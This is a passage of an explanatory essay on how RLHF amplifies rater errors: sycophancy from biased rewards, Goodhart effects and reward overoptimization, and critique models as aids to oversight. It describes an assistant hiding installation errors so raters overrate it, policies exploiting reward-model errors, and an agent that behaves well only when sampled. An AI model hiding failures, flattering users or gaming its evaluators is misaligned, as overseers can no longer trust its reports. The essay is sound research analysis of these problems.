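where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers to the prompt. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average weight, exp(r/β), than correcting ones. Sycophancy on that prompt grows if, and only if, this is so.

If *p* is the starting chance of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time, agreement scores 0.85 higher, and β is 0.5. The weights are then 5.44 and 1, and the chance of agreement rises by 38 points to 78%, as in the earlier table. The factor p(1 − p) shows why the starting model's knowledge matters. If the model agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same biased reward would raise that to about 5%.

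When optimization pressure is weak, each answer's weight is roughly 1 + r/β, and the condition simplifies to the mean-gap condition, under which sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This condition can fail under strong pressure, when a few extreme scores dominate. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections have the higher average, and with β at 4 training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. With β at 2, the rare high-scoring answers get much more weight and training makes the model more sycophantic, which a developer who compared only the averages would miss.

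The final step links the reward to the raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, it takes the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one and converts that share to log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)). It then averages the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap, so a positive average means that weak optimization will increase sycophancy.

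If the reward model fits the shares imperfectly, the conclusion is certain only if the average exceeds a margin. When all the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by two percentage points on average, that margin is about 0.22. Raters who preferred agreement 56% of the time on every pair would just exceed it.

Counting votes can't replace this calculation. If agreement wins 60% of the votes on nine out of every ten pairs and 1% on the tenth, it wins 54% overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins.

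Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using test questions from *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers generated to agree had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

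They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model fully trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The 30 to 40% applies to prompts written to apply pressure, not to ordinary conversations, and even on those prompts the reward was higher for correction most of the time. Some of the gap may also reflect style, because the two instructions produced answers that could differ in length, warmth or assertiveness, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

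Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because they are more likely to share the mistake in it. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture. But that dataset differs from the other two in many ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of users judging answers to their own prompts.

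### When raters see only part of what happened

Some shared errors come from what raters cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by typing commands. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message visible or redirect it to where the user won't find it. A rater who sees no error message therefore cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or the assistant hid the failure.

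Suppose half of all installations succeed, and the assistant at first hides one failure in four. In 100 attempts, 50 screens are clean because the installation worked and 12 or 13 because the assistant hid the error. A rater who believes that a clean screen means success 80% of the time is right. That rater will still prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, so training pushes the assistant toward hiding all its failures. Once it hides them all, a clean screen means success only 50% of the time, and anyone who relies on the old figure overestimates the success rate by 30 points. Even a rater who learns about the change and lowers the estimate to 50% will prefer a clean screen to an error message.

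None of these raters reasons badly, and they all agree. A thousand more would express the same preference, because they wouldn't have seen the hidden message either. Averaging ratings only removes differences between raters, so it can't correct an error caused by a fact they all lack.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for settings where the same events always look the same to the rater. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best given what raters believe about the part they cannot see. If that policy is not truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to raters and leads them to overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which the policy does worse at the task in order to correct raters who underestimate it.

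Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained both faults to the podcast host Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using his childhood chores as an example. A boy told to clean the house inflates his work by sweeping dirt under the couch. He overjustifies it by carrying his broom through the living room on every trip, which takes longer and annoys his parents while they watch television. Emmons added that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent. Trial and error alone can produce it, so the result is compatible with the fifth premise, that the behaviour involves no strategic intent.

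A developer who knows what the raters saw, and what they believed about the parts they didn't see, can build that knowledge into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that this can improve the policy. With that knowledge, the ratings are sometimes enough to recover the true reward. In other cases, two very different rewards would produce exactly the same ratings, so the developer needs new information. Showing raters the full log would solve the installation problem if they had time to read it.

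### How to tell the errors apart

The simplest test is to collect several labels for the same pair. If 20% of labels flip at random on pairs with a clear right answer, two raters will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of AI-generated music, found that two people voting on the same comparison agreed at similar rates, 69% on one question and 72% on another. But two raters would also agree 68% of the time if 80% of all raters shared the same wrong opinion. Repeat labels therefore measure how noisy the ratings are, but not whether the consensus is correct.

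The same caution applies to more elaborate measures of agreement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the reliability of a single person rating text was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average of about nine people reached 0.74. A shared liking for long answers would raise reliability, as would a shared ability to spot mistakes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) predicted one rater's held-back verdict from the others'. The held-back verdict matched the others 3.65 points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. Strong preferences are therefore more consistent, but they may not be more accurate.

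Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters' scores correlated at about 0.17, which the researchers first reported as low but positive agreement. Correlation ignores whether one rater scores everything higher than another, and here the raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was 0.014, about what chance would produce. Even alpha cannot detect a bias that all the raters share.

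To find one of those, the developer needs a sample of labels from someone more trustworthy, such as an expert with enough time and access to sources. The overall error rate is less informative than its direction. Suppose an expert relabels 400 pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees. The original raters were wrong on 80 of them in both of these cases:

| Better answer, according to the expert | Pairs | Errors if random | Errors if raters favour agreement |
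|---|---|---|---|
| The one that agrees | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| The one that corrects | 200 | 40 | 60 |

In the last column, raters are wrong on 10% of the pairs where agreement is right and 30% of the pairs where agreement is wrong. The 20-point difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the raters' problem is missing information, the expert needs to see the full record, or the relabelled sample will contain the same error.

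Relabelling shows that errors correlate with agreement, but agreeable answers may also be longer or warmer. To separate these possibilities, the developer creates a matched pair by changing a single feature of one answer, then asks raters to compare the two versions. They might differ only in an opening sentence that praises the user, in padding, or in whether the answer admits uncertainty. A consistent departure from an even split measures how much raters value that feature. If the effect is 6 points, the size of the largest in the hh-rlhf analysis, the developer needs about 550 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it. The developer can similarly test the effect of hidden information by letting half of the raters see the log.

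### Removing a known bias

The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about raters. A defender of the defect view can accept this and still rely on the second premise, that better supervision shrinks the errors. A developer can measure a bias in one direction and subtract it.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest subtraction that would work. They require that training leave the model no more likely to endorse a false belief than it was at the start, and among the policies that meet this condition they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result. The solution is to run RLHF as usual but subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, where

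λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example λ comes to 0.85, exactly the amount by which the reward overrated agreement, and the chance of agreement stays at 40%. The penalty does not change how training ranks one correction against another, so whatever else the raters taught the model about good corrections survives.

The penalty only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so the 40% present at the start remains. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way of knowing which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, for example in a one-sided choice of facts, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among several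 answers.

A developer can also change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking the labels separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting them so that training does not push the model to agree when users need correcting. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that such repairs cannot remove sycophancy, however much preference data is collected, because it comes from asking which answer is better. Cheng would instead ask raters what is wrong with an answer.

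This is right about buying more labels of the same kind, but Cheng presents no experiments for the stronger claim, and the Community Alignment figures are evidence against it. Those raters also chose between answers, and they slightly favoured the less agreeable ones when users made invalid moral claims.

These remedies all depend on someone thinking of the bias first. There is some reason for optimism, since a list of 23 features predicted crowdworkers' choices about as well as a large reward model did. If rating errors are as regular and describable as Yudkowsky says, an auditor can look for the same patterns that a reward model learns. But two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons, and a quirk that affects one answer in a thousand will hardly change either one's accuracy. If the quirk earns a high reward, training will still make such answers common.

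## What optimization does to rating errors

When raters overrate a rare kind of answer, it becomes more common the harder training pushes for a high score. A developer who uses the model's first answer will seldom get one of these overrated answers, but a developer who generates a thousand answers and keeps the highest-scoring one often will. This is an example of Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

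### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. The regressional form needs only noise in the score. If a score is true quality plus a random error, many of the highest-scoring answers will have errors in their favor, so on average they will be worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are rarely the best players.

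In the extremal form, optimization reaches answers so unusual that the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. In the causal form, score and quality go together only because something else produces both, so raising the score does not improve quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates both with answer length. The example is extremal if longer answers were always better in the training data, since a reward model may then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. It is causal if informative answers merely tend to be long, because padding an answer then raises its score without adding information.

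The adversarial form involves other people, whom *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy. For example, a restaurant owner might post fake reviews, deliberately making the ratings misleading to attract customers. Random errors don't adapt when a website changes its rules, but the owner looks for a way around the new ones.

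### Whether a trained policy is an adversary

Training can exploit a rater's weak points through selection alone. The clearest case is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The model writing the answers doesn't change and never learns the scores, so it cannot be adapting to them.

Gao and colleagues tried this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, the reward model picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado and scored it almost four times as high, although the larger model that the researchers used as their standard of quality rated it far below the sponge. Among a hundred attempts there was simply one that the reward model badly overrated. (Single questions are erratic. With 30,000 candidates, the choice was an answer about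 a pothole, which the larger model liked better than the sponge.)

Reinforcement learning goes further, because the policy changes and can specialise in whatever the reward model overrates. Even then, the policy needs no aim beyond repeating what earned reward. The adversarial form, as defined, requires an agent that has its own aims and could advance them by misleading the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results may not hold for systems capable of them.

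The difference matters for repairing the fault. If selection alone produces the overrated answers, they appear whenever someone samples from the policy, and a good enough judge can count them. But an agent trying to defeat the measurement could behave well in the samples it expects the judge to see.

### When quality and error are independent

The regressional form has an exact solution in its simplest case. Suppose that true quality and rating error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Then

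expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and rating error have equal variance, half of any high score is error on average, and an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Averaging four raters whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the expected quality at a score of 3 to 3 × 1/1.25, or 2.4. If all four raters make the same error, averaging does not reduce it.

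| Raters averaged | Errors independent | Half the error variance shared | All of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The rise in expected quality from 1.5 to 2.4 overstates the benefit a little, because an average of four ratings reaches 3 less often than a single rating does. A single rater gives about 1.7% of answers a score of 3 or more. The top 1.7% by four-rater average starts at an average score of about 2.4, where the expected quality is 1.9. An error that raters share does harm only if it differs between answers, because raters who overrate every answer by the same amount still choose the right ones.

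In all these cases, a higher score still means higher expected quality. A developer who optimizes harder gets less improvement than the scores indicate, but never ends up worse off. If the developer knows the two variances, they can correct for the shortfall. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" If all rating errors were of this kind, rater exploitation would only reduce performance somewhat, much as Simplicia argued from the digit-reading experiments.

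Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. With normal distributions, the multiplier on a high score becomes

(Var(quality) + Cov) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between quality and error. They show that if quality varies more than the error does, the multiplier is positive and quality keeps rising with the score. They call this the benign case, because the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers fades to zero while quality goes on improving.

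Their condition is easy to violate, though. If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of −0.75, which is worse than an answer chosen at random. Rating errors take this form when raters overrate an answer because of its flaws, as they did in the medical example.

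### When extreme errors are not rare enough

So far we have also assumed that very large errors almost never happen. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows, as it does for the normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this chance falls more slowly. Power laws are a common kind. For example, if the chance that an error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*², one error in a million exceeds 1,000.

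In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens as a developer keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of the scores. In most of their cases, they assume that error is independent of quality.

| True quality | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, and the score loses its usefulness very slowly |
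| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top scores, higher means worse |

They call the levelling off weak Goodhart, where further optimization is useless, and the declines strong Goodhart, where it does harm. The decline happens because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a large amount, proportional to the threshold. In one of the distributions they plot, an answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and the answers that reach it average 16.7. An answer of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and the answers that reach 10 average 16. The highest scores therefore come disproportionately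 from the worse answers.

A close correlation between score and quality offers little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with errors like these, a score with a 0.99 correlation to quality becomes risky once a developer keeps less than the top 14%. Safely keeping the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 selection does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

If errors also depend on quality, selecting for the score may make quality fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. The errors have their thickest tail among the worst answers, so those answers get the most extreme scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a related example in which large errors go with low quality, and lighter-tailed errors drive quality to its minimum faster than heavier-tailed ones. To predict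 how bad the outcome will be, a developer therefore needs to know which answers have the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not always prevent this. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily small. When the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can earn its high reward without being any better than the starting model.

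Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers gets a reward above 1,000 through some error, and the policy raises that share to one in a thousand while leaving the rest of its answers unchanged. Average reward rises by at least a point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If rewards above *t* had a light-tailed probability of exp(−t), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 0.99. Under the power law, the policy can also get the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 by raising the share of answers with a reward above a million.

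The penalty therefore does little to prevent errors that the starting model already makes often, as the earlier arithmetic showed, or rare errors with enormous scores, as the theorem showed. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a chat model, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would receive an extreme reward, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

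This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for these two models, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward. It is less informative about ordinary rater exploitation. Kwa and colleagues inferred the tails of the errors from the measured tails of the scores, and they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. A cap would not help in the medical example, where the wrong answer wins by 0.85 points.

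### Where quality peaks

The theorems describe what happens in the limit. To measure what happens before that limit, Gao and colleagues needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

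Gold scores first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

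The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain in quality | Gain if β were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization moves answers away from the reward model's training data. Regressional Goodhart lowers α, since it makes quality rise more slowly than the reward model's score but cannot make quality fall.

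For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, with a gain of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, and quality is back at its starting level by about 55. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Larger reward models did better, with β shrinking smoothly as they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a clear difference, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

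A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold model's score was also nearly the same for both policies. This mildly supports the third premise of the defect view, that errors don't outgrow the fixes as models improve. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and the gold model's judgment didn't get worse as the policy got better, whereas a human rater's might.

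The larger limitation is that the gold model is correct by definition, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its raters, not the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to do what they want. Their curves show the damage from an imperfect copy of the raters and exclude the further damage from exploiting the raters' errors.

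### What later experiments found

The same rise and fall occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length, one of the best-known rating biases, did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

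Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the developer allows. It follows that *K* should grow with the logarithm of *M*. Optimizing less than that wastes data, and optimizing more risks over-optimization. The returns are meagre. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

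Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted closely. It fitted nearly as well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, which supports the claim that a developer can overcome random errors by collecting more labels, though slowly. However, the noise was unbiased, and they have yet to test the formula on human preferences or on a policy that is itself trained.

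One robotics experiment used real human labels and had an objective measure of success. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, had a simulated robot arm search for actions that a learned reward model scored highly. They labelled 300 pairs of video clips of the arm opening a drawer, without knowing which clip was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but failed in all 20 with harder search, although the policy that the search started from had succeeded every time.

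The raters in this case made almost no mistakes. The reward model failed on movements unlike any in its training clips, so better raters alone would not have prevented the failure. Three hundred labels is a small number. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, harder search became safe on the drawer task but not on a second task, where the arm had to slide a plate.

### Stopping early, relabelling and checking

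The simplest precaution is to stop optimizing before quality falls. Under both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, stopping too early loses much less of the possible gain than stopping too late. The table shows the fraction of the best possible gain that remains if a developer stops at half or double the ideal distance *d*.

| | Half the ideal distance | Double the ideal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 0% |
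| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 61% |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve quality at a given divergence, although they caution that this could depend on their settings.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) objects that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because going past that point could lead to an irreversible loss of control. The curves partly support the objection. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering β by 10% moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 11.5, so even a good estimate of β locates the peak only roughly.

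But a developer doesn't have to know the peak in advance if they can check quality during training and return to an earlier version when it drops. Developers can usually do this for a chatbot that has started to flatter people. The objection is much stronger where nobody can measure quality reliably or undo the damage.

Developers can also collect new labels by having raters compare the current policy's answers, then train a new reward model on the results. This brings the unusual answers back within the range of the reward model's training data. If a developer divides the same total distance into *k* rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra gain of βd ln k. In the example above, two rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up.

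Bakshi and Bose likewise found that labelling the robot's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy they tried. But new labels from the same raters still contain their shared biases, and in Gao and colleagues' calculation the α term and its regressional losses stay the same.

Checking quality during training requires a judge that evaluates the current policy's answers and that training does not optimize against. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute, because those comparisons come from the old distribution of answers. In the robot experiments, that accuracy stayed between 75% and 97% while harder search cut true performance by as much as 76%.

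It also has to be free of the raters' biases. Suppose a judge favors persuasive answers as the raters do, so its scores follow the best-of-n curve from the earlier table with α = 1, when unbiased scores would give α = 0.6. A developer relying on those scores would stop at about 147 candidates. True quality would have peaked at about 10, and by 147 more than two-fifths of the real gain would be lost.

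## Expert raters and AI-assisted critique

A developer who wants less biased judgments than the original raters gave can hire subject experts, give raters more time, sources and tools, or have several people judge each answer and settle their disagreements. The second premise of the defect view, that better supervision shrinks the errors, depends on how well these measures work and how much they cost.

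### Choosing raters and giving them time

Cheap raters can cost more than expensive ones once researchers discard unusable work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, online workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students $68.75. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 online workers, which raised the online workers' cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Testing people first avoids some of this waste. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took a paid test in marking errors in model-written text, and the researchers invited only 50 of them to do the main task, at about £10.70 an hour.

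In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 online raters whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote with five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a five-person vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must have shared many of their errors. Voting also raised the labour per sentence from about two and a half minutes to 13.

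When people from the same pool did the task again in a later round, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%, a bigger gain than voting had produced. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice. However, raters in the later round completed about 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first, so extra time may explain part of the improvement. (The later figure includes some raters who had AI assistance.)

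Raters with both expertise and time still miss many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) hired programmers with a median of five years' experience in Python to review code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than a language model did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the programmers' reviews being short, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The study did not vary the time or the level of expertise, so its results don't show how much either helps.

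Access to sources can even backfire. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### How a critique model works

A critique model is a language model that is given a question and an answer and lists possible flaws in the answer. The rater still gives the verdict, but can check the listed flaws, which is usually easier than finding them unaided.

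OpenAI built an early version, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). People wrote summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting, and criticized summaries that a model had written. OpenAI then trained models to imitate both the summaries and the criticisms. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was about the same for flaws that human writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

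OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was the language model that outperformed the programmers in the study by McAleese and colleagues. To train it, contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of each altered program, rating whether each critique identified the inserted bug, left out anything serious, or listed things that weren't problems. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by ordinary RLHF.

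The planted bugs give the raters a known answer. A contractor who inserted a bug can see at once that a critique missed it, but a contractor reading unaltered code may miss the same bug as the critic. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

To review a new program, the system generates 28 candidate critiques. It adds a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage of code the critique quotes and comments on, then picks the critique with the highest total. The rater's form opens with that critique's comments filled in, and the rater can delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but added new ones less often.

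Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Model critics also reported many more imaginary or trivial problems than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT covered far more of the serious problems than contractors working alone. They covered no more than CriticGPT did by itself, but they raised fewer false alarms.

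McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of cases, a second rater who saw the critique agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of such answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, since raters saw critiques only for answers that it had flagged, and some may have accepted mistaken complaints. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary rating had missed many flawed answers.

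### When the extra false alarms are worth it

A larger bonus for quoted passages makes CriticGPT's critiques longer, so they catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Suppose that a rater working alone rejects half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and that with a critic these figures rise to 75% and 10%. The effect on 1,000 labels depends on how often the policy is wrong:

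| | Rater alone | Rater with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 50% | 75% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 10% |
| Mistaken labels if 30% of answers are wrong | 185 | 145 |
| Mistaken labels if 10% of answers are wrong | 95 | 115 |

If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, the critic reduces the number of mistaken labels when

w × (rise in wrong answers rejected) > (1 − w) × (rise in right answers rejected)

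Here the break-even point is one wrong answer in six. Once the policy is wrong less often than that, the same critic adds more mistakes than it removes.

Counting mistaken labels is the right test if the developer wants to estimate the policy's accuracy or pick out good examples for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning depends on something else, which is how much more reward a right answer earns than a wrong one. If approval earns 1 and rejection 0, the average difference is

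share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected

The critic raises this from 0.45 to 0.65, no matter how often the policy is wrong. It therefore strengthens the incentive to be right even in the last row of the table, where it increases the number of mistaken labels.

This reasoning fails if the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of answer. Suppose the critic leads raters to reject 60% of correct but unconventional solutions and only 50% of fluent wrong ones. The difference averaged over all answers could still be 0.65, but the policy would receive more reward for a fluent wrong answer (0.5) than for a correct but unconventional one (0.4). McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

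One way to limit the damage is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets this goal for proof-checking software, which should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping rejections of valid ones below a small tolerance. The notes describe verification as "the expensive step" because AI systems now produce papers much faster than people can referee them.

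### Whether assistance helps with a stronger model

CriticGPT and the programmers reviewed short pieces of code written by a model that CriticGPT could match in ability. More recent trials have tested whether help still works when the AI system is better at the task than its human rater.

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and gives a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, while the human majority's was 71.3%. Sending just those sentences, about 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

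The researchers then gave the raters of those difficult sentences different parts of the fact-checker's work. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the fact-checker was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, and the overall gain disappeared. With evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

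Some of that final improvement may have come from practice, because the raters who saw evidence worked in a later round than the unassisted raters they were compared with. In the last round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Practised raters with no assistance brought the combined system to 90.3%.

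Recchia and colleagues found a similar limit. In their study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly, and participants were told that the model was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

A reanalysis of an earlier, more encouraging experiment suggests why it worked. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Deferring only on unfamiliar questions stops helping once the model knows everything the rater knows.

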